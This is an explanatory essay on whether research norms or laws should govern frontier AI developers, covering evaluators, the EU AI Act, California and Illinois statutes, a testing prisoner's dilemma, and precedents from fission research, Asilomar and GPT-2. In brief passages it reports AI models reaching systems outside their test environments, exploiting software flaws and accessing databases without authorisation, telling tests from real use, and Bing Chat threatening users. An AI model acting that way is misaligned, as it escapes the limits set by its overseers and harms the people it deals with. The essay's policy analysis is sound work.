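# Research norms and regulation as responses to the risks of advanced AI

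## Who can set rules for AI developers

The governance of advanced AI is the set of rules and institutions that shape how people build, test, release and use the most capable AI systems. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review of the field, includes norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions. It lists many actors with some influence: AI companies and people within them, suppliers of chips and cloud computing, universities, governments, standard-setting bodies, international organisations, the press and the public. Advanced AI systems are general-purpose models, which learn from very large datasets and can write, program, interpret images or operate a computer. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), building one from scratch had come to cost hundreds of millions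 of dollars by the end of 2025, so only a few companies do it.

Rules for AI developers come mainly from the AI field itself and from government. Research-level responses are rules that researchers, conferences, journals or companies set for themselves, enforced by peers or employers or through reputation. Policy-level responses are rules that a government or other public body sets and backs with legal power.

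One research-level response comes from evaluators, the organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, several of them have adopted AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for their work that includes questions about how a test went and what conflicts of interest the tester has. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, published such a disclosure after examining OpenAI's Astra model before release. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days but gave it four, while according to AEF-1 an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more. No law obliged OpenAI to allow more time, so the pressure on the company comes from the disclosure being public.

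The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce that duty. It can request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. By the end of August, the Office had sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no summary and had stayed out of its informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The duty dated from the year before, so statutes also need enforcement. But a company that gives the Office a false or incomplete answer risks a fine, whereas OpenAI faced no such risk with SecureBio.

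### Between a norm and a law

Many rules are not clearly research norms or regulation. To classify one, it helps to ask who wrote it and what happens to a company that ignores it.

The simplest mixture is the voluntary commitment, a public promise by a company, often made to a government, with no legal penalty for breaking it. On 29 September 2026 executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed one with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: controls that monitor a model's abilities and conduct during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator who checks them again, and an independent committee of the board that receives the reports. The document has no legal force, as Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent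 AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, though Trump told journalists that it was "morally binding", and its text allows for the steps to become law later. A government's involvement strengthens a promise mainly through that possibility, because a company that breaks its word then risks legislation as well as damage to its reputation.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had not signed. The Act still binds Meta, which must find its own way to show compliance.

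Specialist bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), publish technical standards that specify how to do a job properly. A standard is binding only if a contract or law refers to it. California now has two laws that refer to standards. The state's frontier law requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. According to the text of a later statute in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the framework must also describe how the developer takes account of national and international standards. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's controls for compliance with California law must register with the state and file a procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those of ISO and NIST, according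 to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

Safety frameworks show how a company practice can become a legal requirement. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. California then required the largest developers to publish one, but let them decide most of its content.

The newest form is the independent verification organization, a private body that a government certifies or licenses to assess AI developers. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for the idea, describes a system in which the state sets safety goals, private bodies compete to work out technical criteria and check products against them, and companies choose whether to take part. Companies that pass earn a seal of approval and some evidence to use in court if they are sued. Fathom argues that governments lack the technical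 capacity to keep up with AI and that industry cannot police itself. One worry is that verifiers who compete for developers' business will go easy on them. California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, partly addresses this by allowing a verifier to charge the company it assesses market rates but barring fees that depend on the result.

Under SB 813, the state will approve verifiers, but developers do not have to hire one. The state's agency has until 2028 to write the criteria, although a later executive order moved some deadlines up by about a year. A July 2026 Illinois law, by contrast, requires large developers to retain an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would combine the two approaches, with the federal government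 licensing verification organizations and large frontier developers retaining them for audits (DLA Piper, 2026).

### The life of a frontier model

What each of these rules can achieve depends on when it applies. Bengio and colleagues divide a model's development into stages, which overlap in practice, and different people know enough to object at each stage.

A developer's staff and contractors begin by collecting training examples from across the internet, removing duplicates and filtering out material they don't want. Companies usually don't disclose where the data came from or what they removed. Sometimes they have good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets and security, but secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed work. The developer has the most control at this stage, because researchers have shown that filtering the data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous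 knowledge about biological threats. Copyright holders and regulators can also act, but mostly later, and they depend on what the company discloses.

In pre-training, the main training run, a model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Some developers own their chips, but others rent them from suppliers, who may know that a very large run is under way and could in principle refuse to serve it. Governments can restrict access to chips. They can also decide which developers a law covers by setting a threshold in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. However, developers can now also improve a model's performance by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and a count of training operations doesn't include that computation.

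Post-training turns the result into a product the company can sell. Developers reward the outputs they want, penalise those they don't, run tests, and repeat until the model meets their specifications. During this stage the company learns a great deal about the model's abilities and conduct, and can still change both. Outsiders know what the company chooses to tell them. An employee who disagrees with a decision can object to managers or, in some cases, go to a regulator. The European Commission has opened a whistleblower tool for reporting violations of the AI Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

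A company may use a new model internally before the public hears of it, and this is when outsiders know least about it. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public, and that outsiders neither use nor understand them. A rule that takes effect only at release does not cover these systems, which leaves intervention largely to the company's managers, board and staff. Some recent plans would bring outsiders into the companies. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would get access similar to an employee's, and the California governor's executive order contemplates placing verification organizations on site at frontier companies.

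Many more people can step in at release. The developer usually publishes a system card, which reports the model's abilities, limits and test results but may include few details of how the developer reached those results. Outside evaluators may have had a chance to warn the company, often on 10 to 14 days' notice, as Dave Kasten of the nonprofit Palisade Research told NPR. The company's board can hold the model back. In Europe, the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). By this point, though, the company has already paid for the training, and it may lose customers to a less cautious competitor with every week of further testing.

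While a model is in use, developers continue to retrain it on new material and connect it to new tools and databases, so the version that customers use may differ from the one that evaluators tested. Customers, and companies that build products on the model, also see failures that did not appear in testing. Those companies can report suspected violations by the model's provider to the Commission. A developer can restrict or switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that the developer has published for download.

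### The dangers and the three practices

Four dangers recur in arguments over these rules. First, people may use a model to break into computer systems or develop a biological weapon. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Second, a model may act against its developer's intentions, as when models reached systems outside their test environments in cases that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed in 2026. Third, thieves may copy a model's weights and run it without monitoring or safeguards. Fourth, AI may come to do all the work of building stronger AI, which is known as recursive self-improvement. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) warns that this could set off an explosive rise in capability.

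Three practices are supposed to get knowledge about these dangers out of the company, or at least to its decision-makers, early enough to act on. In training-data disclosure, the developer reports what went into a model, usually in a summary written as free prose or on a fixed form. Pre-release evaluation tests what the model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold, before outsiders can use it. Independent review is a check by people who do not work for the developer. An audit is a stricter form of review, in which the reviewer sees non-public information and compares the developer's claims with a stated standard.

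These practices overlap but are not interchangeable. A company that thoroughly tests its own model has evaluated it, but without independent review. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedures without testing the model. This distinction explains why NPR could report in 2026 that no law requires third-party evaluations of models, while Levi and colleagues described a compulsory third-party audit in Illinois the same year. The Illinois auditor examines the developer's compliance, not the model's capabilities.

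All this is more pressing in late 2026 than a year earlier. Singer and colleagues observe that incidents have now been documented for risks that were hypothetical when California passed its frontier AI law. They also say that a government that acts before it has enough evidence may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed. Tests are the usual way to get that evidence, but they have become harder to trust because models more often distinguish a test from real use. The EU has started to enforce a statute while the White House has chosen, for now, to rely on promises, so the same companies must deal with both approaches at once.

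## Deciding whether a practice should be a norm or a law

Whether a promise is enough depends mostly on the practice. Someone who must choose between a norm and a law for safety testing, say, or for the security of a model can get most of the way with six questions:

1. Who knows enough to specify the practice?
2. How many actors must follow it?
3. What does an actor gain by ignoring it?
4. Can outsiders see who complies?
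5. Who bears the harm when it fails?
6. How fast does the right method change?

The answers bear on different decisions, so they should not simply be added up. Large gains from cheating, poor visibility and harm to outsiders are reasons to make a rule legally binding, while scarce expertise and fast-changing methods are reasons to keep technical detail out of a statute. Many AI practices have both sets of features, and for these the law can impose a short duty and leave the technical content to people who can revise it.

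### How the answers bear on the choice

People who don't understand the work tend to write rules that are too vague to constrain anyone, or so specific that a company can satisfy them without reducing the danger. Much of the expertise on frontier models is inside the companies that develop them. Singer and colleagues explain that California therefore trusts these companies to design their own risk management and has public bodies check their claims. But the people best able to write a rule are often the ones it would constrain. A government has less reason to defer to developers where independent evaluators or a government institute know as much as the developers do.

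The number of actors matters because a norm depends on people noticing a breach and caring about it. That is easier in a small field whose members know each other, as when molecular biologists agreed at Asilomar in 1975 to limit their own experiments. It also matters whether the practice still works when one actor drops out. If nine of ten developers publish their test results, the public still learns about nine models. But safeguards on a dangerous capability achieve little if even one developer offers an equivalent model for download without them. A practice that works only if everyone follows it is a poor candidate for a norm, and a difficult one for a national law, since some developers will be outside the law's jurisdiction.

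A numerical example shows what a defector gains. Suppose two companies each have a model ready and must decide whether to spend another month testing it. The customers they compete for are worth 10 in total. If both release at the same time, each gets 5. If one skips the testing and releases a month early, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Testing costs 1. Each untested release also costs each company an expected 2, because a serious accident would scare customers away from the whole industry.

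| | B tests | B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −1, B gets 6 |
| **A skips testing** | A gets 6, B gets −1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Company A does better by skipping the tests whether or not B tests. It gets 6 instead of 4 if B tests, and 1 instead of −1 if B doesn't. B faces the same choice, so both skip and get 1 each, although each would have got 4 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even if neither company is reckless and the managers of both sincerely wish that everyone tested.

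A company gains 2 by skipping testing in either column, so testing is the better choice if the penalty for skipping lowers its payoff by more than 2 on average. The penalty could be a fine or a loss of customers or staff. If the chance of getting caught is only one in four, the penalty has to exceed 8.

A norm can also hold if the companies face the same choice with every new model and each will stop testing permanently once the other has skipped it. A company that skips testing then gets 6 now and 1 in every later round, instead of the 4 it would get each round by continuing to test. Testing is the better choice as long as the company values the next round at least 40% as much as the present one. A company that is running out of money, or that thinks this release could settle the contest for good, will not value it that much.

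The result also depends on the size of the head start. If the early release won less than 6 of the 10, testing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the norm would need no enforcement. Whether competition makes a norm hopeless, or good intentions can sustain it, depends on these quantities, which differ a lot from one practice to another.

People can penalize a violation only if they can see it. Journalists, customers and rivals can see when a company leaves a section out of a public document, but only staff know whether it follows a rule about what happens on its private servers. A law can help by giving officials a right to inspect, but not every law does. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the US advocacy group ARI, argues that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, holds companies to their own published commitments but includes no systematic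 way to verify that they keep them, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Technical monitoring doesn't remove the problem. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models while they are in use. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but they are ready to use only if the company running the model cooperates.

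The table covers only the two companies. If each untested release also did expected harm worth 10 to the public, two companies that skipped testing would earn 2 between them and cause 20 in damage. Economists call such a cost an externality. A company has a reason to prevent harm to itself even without a rule, and its customers can take their business elsewhere. Members of the public who aren't customers don't have that option. They can sue afterwards, but no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic. SB 53 addresses harm on this scale. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could lead to more than fifty deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage, according to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*.

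The last question, about speed, matters because rules go out of date. A legislature may take years to pass a statute and just as long to amend it, while a group of evaluators can revise a shared method in weeks. An outdated rule wastes effort and reassures people who should be worried. Legal thresholds based on training computation, for example, can become outdated as designs change. Ansari explains that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design may take only 10^24 in another that computes for longer when it answers.

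### The case for norms

The argument for norms starts from the harm a premature law would do. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Thierer (2023) contrasts "permissionless innovation", under which people may generally build and try new things, with the precautionary principle, under which they must first show a regulator that a technology is safe. Thierer favours permissionless innovation as a default because refusing permission causes harms that are hard to see: products that never appear, higher prices, slower growth and fewer jobs. Refusal also stops people learning by trial and error. According to historical work that Thierer cites, regulation cut this learning short in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation.

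Thierer's alternative is soft law, meaning informal rules, norms and agreements, often drawn up by professional bodies. It is quick to write and change, and the people who write it know the technology. It can also apply across borders where a treaty can't. Thierer expects many countries to refuse any ban or pause while their adversaries keep developing AI, which may sometimes leave soft law as the only option.

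A legal duty often has a fixed cost that a company with thousands of employees can absorb but a laboratory of ten people may be unable to. Early mistakes can also last. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) gives the example of the internet, whose early technical choices persisted even after the risks had become clear. The report takes this as a reason to build in safety early, but a badly designed statute can persist in the same way.

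This argument relies on trial and error, which works when errors are small enough to survive and visible enough to learn from. Thierer accepts that some uses of AI may need precaution, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition. Much of the paper argues against bans, pauses and a global regulator, so it is less persuasive against a national requirement to publish test results. Speed also doesn't help if companies ignore what they have agreed to, and their scores for keeping their 2023 promises to the White House vary widely.

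### The case for law

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) base the case for law partly on two features of frontier models. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release, when users discover a better way of prompting a model or connect it to new tools. A regulator who supervises only hospitals or power stations may therefore miss the place where the danger arises. Developers also can't reliably prevent misuse, because users find ways around the refusals that models are trained to give to harmful requests.

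The third feature is that capabilities spread. Building a frontier model already cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one costs far less, so many more people can misuse a model than can build one. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it). Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. Even when the original developer kept a model's weights private, other developers commonly matched or improved on a newly announced result within one or two years.

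Because of these features, most of the possible harm falls on people who have no dealings with the developer, and one careless company can undo the caution of the rest. Anderljung and colleagues call self-regulation an important first step but doubt that it will be enough. They want governments to help set safety standards, to require registration and reporting so that regulators know what companies are building, and to enforce compliance, possibly through licences. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues against waiting for release because a foreign competitor could steal a model trained on a poorly secured computing cluster.

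This is a good argument for legal force but a weaker one for any particular statute. Anderljung and colleagues admit that their definition of frontier AI is too imprecise to use in regulation, and they warn against overregulation as well as delay. Some of them worked for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, and large developers could gain from licences that small rivals struggle to obtain. That is a reason to examine the design of a licensing scheme closely, but not to dismiss the argument.

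Thierer disagrees with Anderljung and colleagues mostly about whether society can recover from its mistakes. If AI does a little harm at a time, people can wait to see the harm and then correct it, and norms have time to develop. But if the first serious failure could be irreversible, the rule has to exist beforehand, when there is little direct evidence that it is needed.

### How much evidence a law needs

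That problem became acute during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Calls for "evidence-based policy" suddenly multiplied around the bill. Transformer, a publication about AI, observed at the time that many came from people who doubted that AI would ever pose catastrophic risks. The implication was that lawmakers should not act on such risks until they knew more.

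Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) defended a careful version of the view the same month in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that "highly committal policy" should meet a "high evidentiary standard", because a major law based on a poor understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with a search engine. They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible discoveries to policy responses in advance. People who disagree about how likely a discovery is could still agree on what to do if it happens.

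Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023. Researchers study what is easy to measure and neglect diffuse effects on society. A record of success is weak evidence about rare disasters, since the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it. Most academic computer scientists have also, at some point, worked for large technology companies or taken their funding.

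Casper and colleagues point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies also called for more evidence and used the delay to protect their business. Such calls can therefore be a tactic, though this history doesn't show that any particular call is one. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as a single camp. They note that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta, had industry ties that the article did not disclose. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't rebut the argument about committal policy.

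Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. But they argue that it strengthens the case for process rules, because requiring documentation, testing and reporting would give governments the information about AI that they lack.

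The papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. The 2024 article had recommended more transparency and early warning systems, and suggested that a registry of capable models might help. It was vaguer about whether governments should require any of this, and on that question Casper and colleagues make the stronger argument. A company has little reason to volunteer a worrying test result, so waiting for evidence before legislating can mean waiting for evidence that only a law would produce. Their distinction is less clear in practice, however. A duty to test before release is a process rule, but a three-month test delays the product much as a three-month ban would.

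The California report addressed the same problem in June 2025. Rishi Bommasani, the first author of the 2024 article, was one of its two lead writers. The report took the term "evidence dilemma", for the choice between acting too early and waiting too long, from an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. In the worst case, a government waits and capabilities jump so suddenly that it can no longer prevent the harm. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues took a broad view of evidence, including simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with other industries, and noted that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode.

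They proposed resolving the dilemma with policies that generate evidence: public disclosure, access for outside researchers, protection for whistleblowers, and reports of harmful incidents. SB 53 followed within months, and *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes it as a blueprint for such measures. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. The first aim of these laws is to find out what companies are doing and what their models can do, so that later rules can be based on that evidence.

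The approach has two weaknesses. The regulated companies supply much of the evidence, which is why ARI's complaint about verification is serious. And if a law requires evidence to be gathered without specifying what would justify the next step, the gathering can continue for a long time. The 2024 blueprint would help with the second problem, because a legislature could decide in advance which findings would trigger a stricter duty.

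In 2024, members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. By November 2026, Singer and colleagues had reported that models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and had got into outside databases without authorisation. These findings support binding rules on cybersecurity more directly than rules on biological weapons, where the public evidence still comes mostly from tests. A legislature can reflect this difference by setting separate standards for the two dangers.

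### What gets the work funded

Research on what happens inside companies suggests that norms and laws are not alternatives, although both sides have tended to treat them that way. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of "responsible AI" work, the industry's name for work on issues such as fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. The studies appeared between 2019 and August 2025, and most relied on interviews with the people who do this work.

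More than 120 of the studies found that companies often put this work behind the rest of AI development. Teams lacked people, time and money, and managers resisted proposals that would delay a launch. Start-ups struggled most. This gives some support to the worry that legal duties burden small companies most, but it also means that small companies are the least likely to do the work unprompted.

Deng and colleagues call compliance with current and expected regulation "a powerful lever" for getting companies to invest. Employees cite legal risk to persuade managers, who can treat an ethical request as optional but not access to a regulated market. Even a law that is not yet in force can have this effect, because companies create roles and write internal policies in anticipation. Consistent with this, European practitioners often traced their awareness of these issues to the GDPR, the EU's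 data protection law, and privacy, the most heavily regulated concern, ranked first in the four studies that compared concerns.

The review cites six studies for the claim about the lever. These mostly record what practitioners said, and none measured budgets before and after a law. Few of the 161 studies deal with generative AI, and Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as places that researchers still need to study. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, whose parent company is subject to many of these rules. Still, so many studies describe the same shortage of resources that the choice of interviewees probably doesn't explain it.

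A law can also lead to what Deng and colleagues call symbolic compliance, where a company sets up committees and documents that satisfy the regulator but makes the same decisions as before, without becoming safer. They point to Lauren Edelman's research on American employers, who added personnel procedures in response to anti-discrimination law. Courts accepted the procedures as evidence of good faith even where little had changed. Deng and colleagues suspect that something similar is already happening in AI.

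Legal exposure, then, leads companies to fund staff and time but doesn't ensure that they use them well. The staff often rely on methods from research and voluntary practice, such as open-source tools for measuring bias, model cards, and NIST's risk management framework. If a legislature acts before such methods exist, companies will probably comply only symbolically. Without legal pressure, companies may admire a good published method but not fund its use. In many cases it makes sense to develop the method as a norm while lawmakers make it credible that a legal duty will follow.

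### A reporting format and the protection of weights

The first example is a standard format for reporting test results, in which developers would state which version of a model they tested, what tools it could use, how long the testers had and who paid them. Evaluators know best what belongs in the format, and they are still working that out. The California report found no common standards for measuring how much AI adds to human abilities, and described current techniques as ad hoc. Only a few developers need to use the format, and it remains useful if one of them refuses. Refusing saves a few days of work at most, and anyone can spot a missing field. A poor format would mislead readers, but they could complain and its authors could fix it quickly.

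The format for reporting the results of model tests should be a norm rather than a law, because it will need frequent revision. A legislature that fixed the format in 2023 would probably have left out whether the model noticed that it was being tested, which by 2026 is one of the first things a reader needs to know.

A developer with alarming findings gains a great deal by keeping quiet, so a norm may not be enough to get them published. California has made publication a legal duty. According to Brookings, a developer must publish a transparency report, including a summary of the model's capabilities, before releasing or modifying a frontier model. Evaluators can still improve the form of these reports.

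The answers are almost the opposite for protecting model weights from theft. Knowledge is less of an obstacle, because computer security is an established profession. Companies know their own systems, while governments often know more about how foreign states attack. Everyone who holds the weights, including any cloud provider that stores a copy, has to protect them, because a single lapse is enough for a theft. Weaker security saves a company money and spares its researchers the inconvenience of access controls. The company has some reason to take care, because it would lose a valuable asset in a theft, but its losses don't include the harm that strangers would suffer if the thief passed the model on.

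Outsiders can't see how well a company guards its model weights, and publishing the full details would help attackers, so a company's reputation can't depend much on its security. Methods of attack change quickly, but the aim of preventing unauthorised copying stays the same, so a law can state that aim and leave the technical measures to a standard that specialists update. These points favour a legal duty to protect the weights, with confidential inspection by a regulator or an auditor. The duty would start during training, because the weights can be stolen before release.

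SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks the "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). But each company still chooses how demanding those practices are. Given the answers above, weight security also needs a minimum standard set by someone other than the developer, and an inspector who can check that the developer meets it.

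## How rules set by scientists have held up

Scientists have tried several times to restrain their own work before any law required it. Nuclear physicists did so in 1939, molecular biologists in 1974, OpenAI in 2019 and the organisers of a large machine-learning conference in 2020. Some of these attempts worked, for fairly clear reasons.

### Fission research, 1939–1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi persecution, worried about nuclear chain reactions years before anyone knew how to start one. In 1935 he suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that the leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work and found secrecy alien to science.

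In January 1939 news reached New York that uranium nuclei can split. If a splitting nucleus releases neutrons, they can split more nuclei, and a bomb might be possible. By mid-March two groups had detected these neutrons, one at Columbia University, where Szilard worked with Enrico Fermi, and one in Paris under Frédéric Joliot. The Paris group published its finding. Szilard and his friends then proposed that scientists keep submitting papers to journals, to establish who was first, but that the journals delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime.

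Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority. Two prominent British physicists supported it, Niels Bohr joined despite his doubts, and a group in Washington promised to withhold future papers. Joliot refused in early April. He believed in open science, and his group doubted that everyone would keep to the pact. The group also risked losing the money it needed to develop nuclear power if others published first. An inaccurate news report had led the French to think that the main facts were already leaking out in America. The US government's official history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, instead attributes his refusal to a letter that an American journal had printed before all the Americans had joined.

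Much like a company that expects its rival to skip testing, Joliot stood to lose by holding back alone, whatever he thought of the danger. The Columbia group then published too. On 22 April the Paris group published its estimate of the number of neutrons released, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research.

A year later a similar plan worked. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded American journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. A committee of physicists read each one and told the editor whether to publish. Breit said he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so that authors would get credit. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, although no law required anyone to take part. Germany was overrunning France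 at the time, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley wrote that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

The secrecy probably hindered German reactor research. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor, and a senior colleague at Columbia persuaded him not to publish the figure. German scientists later got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, but never obtained enough of it. A norm of secrecy can still fail when everyone means to follow it. In June 1940, two Berkeley physicists published a step towards making plutonium because they hadn't seen its connection to fission. Breit's arrangement was never formally abandoned during the war, but there were soon few papers to review because most American physicists had gone into war work.

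### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1979

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different species. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg postponed an experiment after a colleague warned that bacteria carrying tumour genes might infect laboratory workers. In July 1974 a group led by Berg published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The pause had a planned end, which made it easier to accept than a permanent ban.

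The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, with about 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists. Its participants agreed that most of the research should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* describes four levels of containment. The lowest required researchers to wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench, while the highest required airlocks, showers on leaving, and filtered or incinerated exhaust air. For riskier work, researchers also had to use bacteria that survive poorly outside a laboratory. The participants deferred a few kinds of experiment, including the cloning of toxin genes.

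The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funded most of this research, turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Scientists who ignored them could lose their grants. This makes Asilomar a weaker precedent for pure self-regulation than people often suppose. The biologists wrote the rules and observed the first moratorium voluntarily, but a public funder enforced the guidelines that followed.

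Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate recombinant DNA research between 1976 and 1979, and none passed. The NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, preferred guidelines partly because he could revise them more easily than a law. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, he relaxed the guidelines from January 1979, after experiments with the common gut bacterium *E. coli* had caused no harm. Thierer would want soft law to adapt to evidence in this way.

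The NIH did not fund private laboratories, so it could not make them follow the guidelines by threatening to withdraw grants. According to the library's account, the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies compelled the few private laboratories then using the technique to comply. But Time's *Doomsday*, written while Congress was still debating, called industry laboratories "previously unregulated".

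Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would transfer. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004), he credited its success to scientists who raised the alarm about their own work and acted before entrenched opposition had formed. He thought later disputes involved too much economic self-interest and too many conflicts of values. Historians still disagree about the conference. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that, at a 2025 anniversary meeting, one of the organisers described three competing views of it: a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of science, and an elitist exercise that excluded others. *Taking responsibility*, written for the same anniversary, argues that self-regulation may win public acquiescence for a while but has eventually led to distrust.

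### Two experiments in machine learning

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. It released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, or weights. The company's stated worry was that people might use the full model "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI released larger versions in stages:

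| Date in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages to leave time between releases for analysing risks and benefits, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Many machine-learning researchers accused the company of seeking publicity and making its work harder to check, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the experiment.

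Other researchers also held back their models for a while, although OpenAI could not compel them to. OpenAI reported in its six-month review that by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had publicly released a full-size model. The company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted staged release for their own models. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he would publish a replica in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers.

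OpenAI withheld the full model for less than nine months. By the time it published the model in November, other developers had released larger ones, and OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The lack of evidence could mean that the delay helped or that the model was never very dangerous. The delay did produce useful evidence. In a Cornell survey, readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version released in August, so the final release added little credibility. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda.

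NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, tried a broader norm in 2020. Every paper submitted had to include a statement of its possible effects on society, good and bad. Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns, and ethics advisers then examined the 13 flagged papers that had strong technical reviews. The organisers rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as rewriting the statement or removing a problematic dataset, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021). The conference chairs, quoted on the blog Computational Complexity (2021), considered the review a success.

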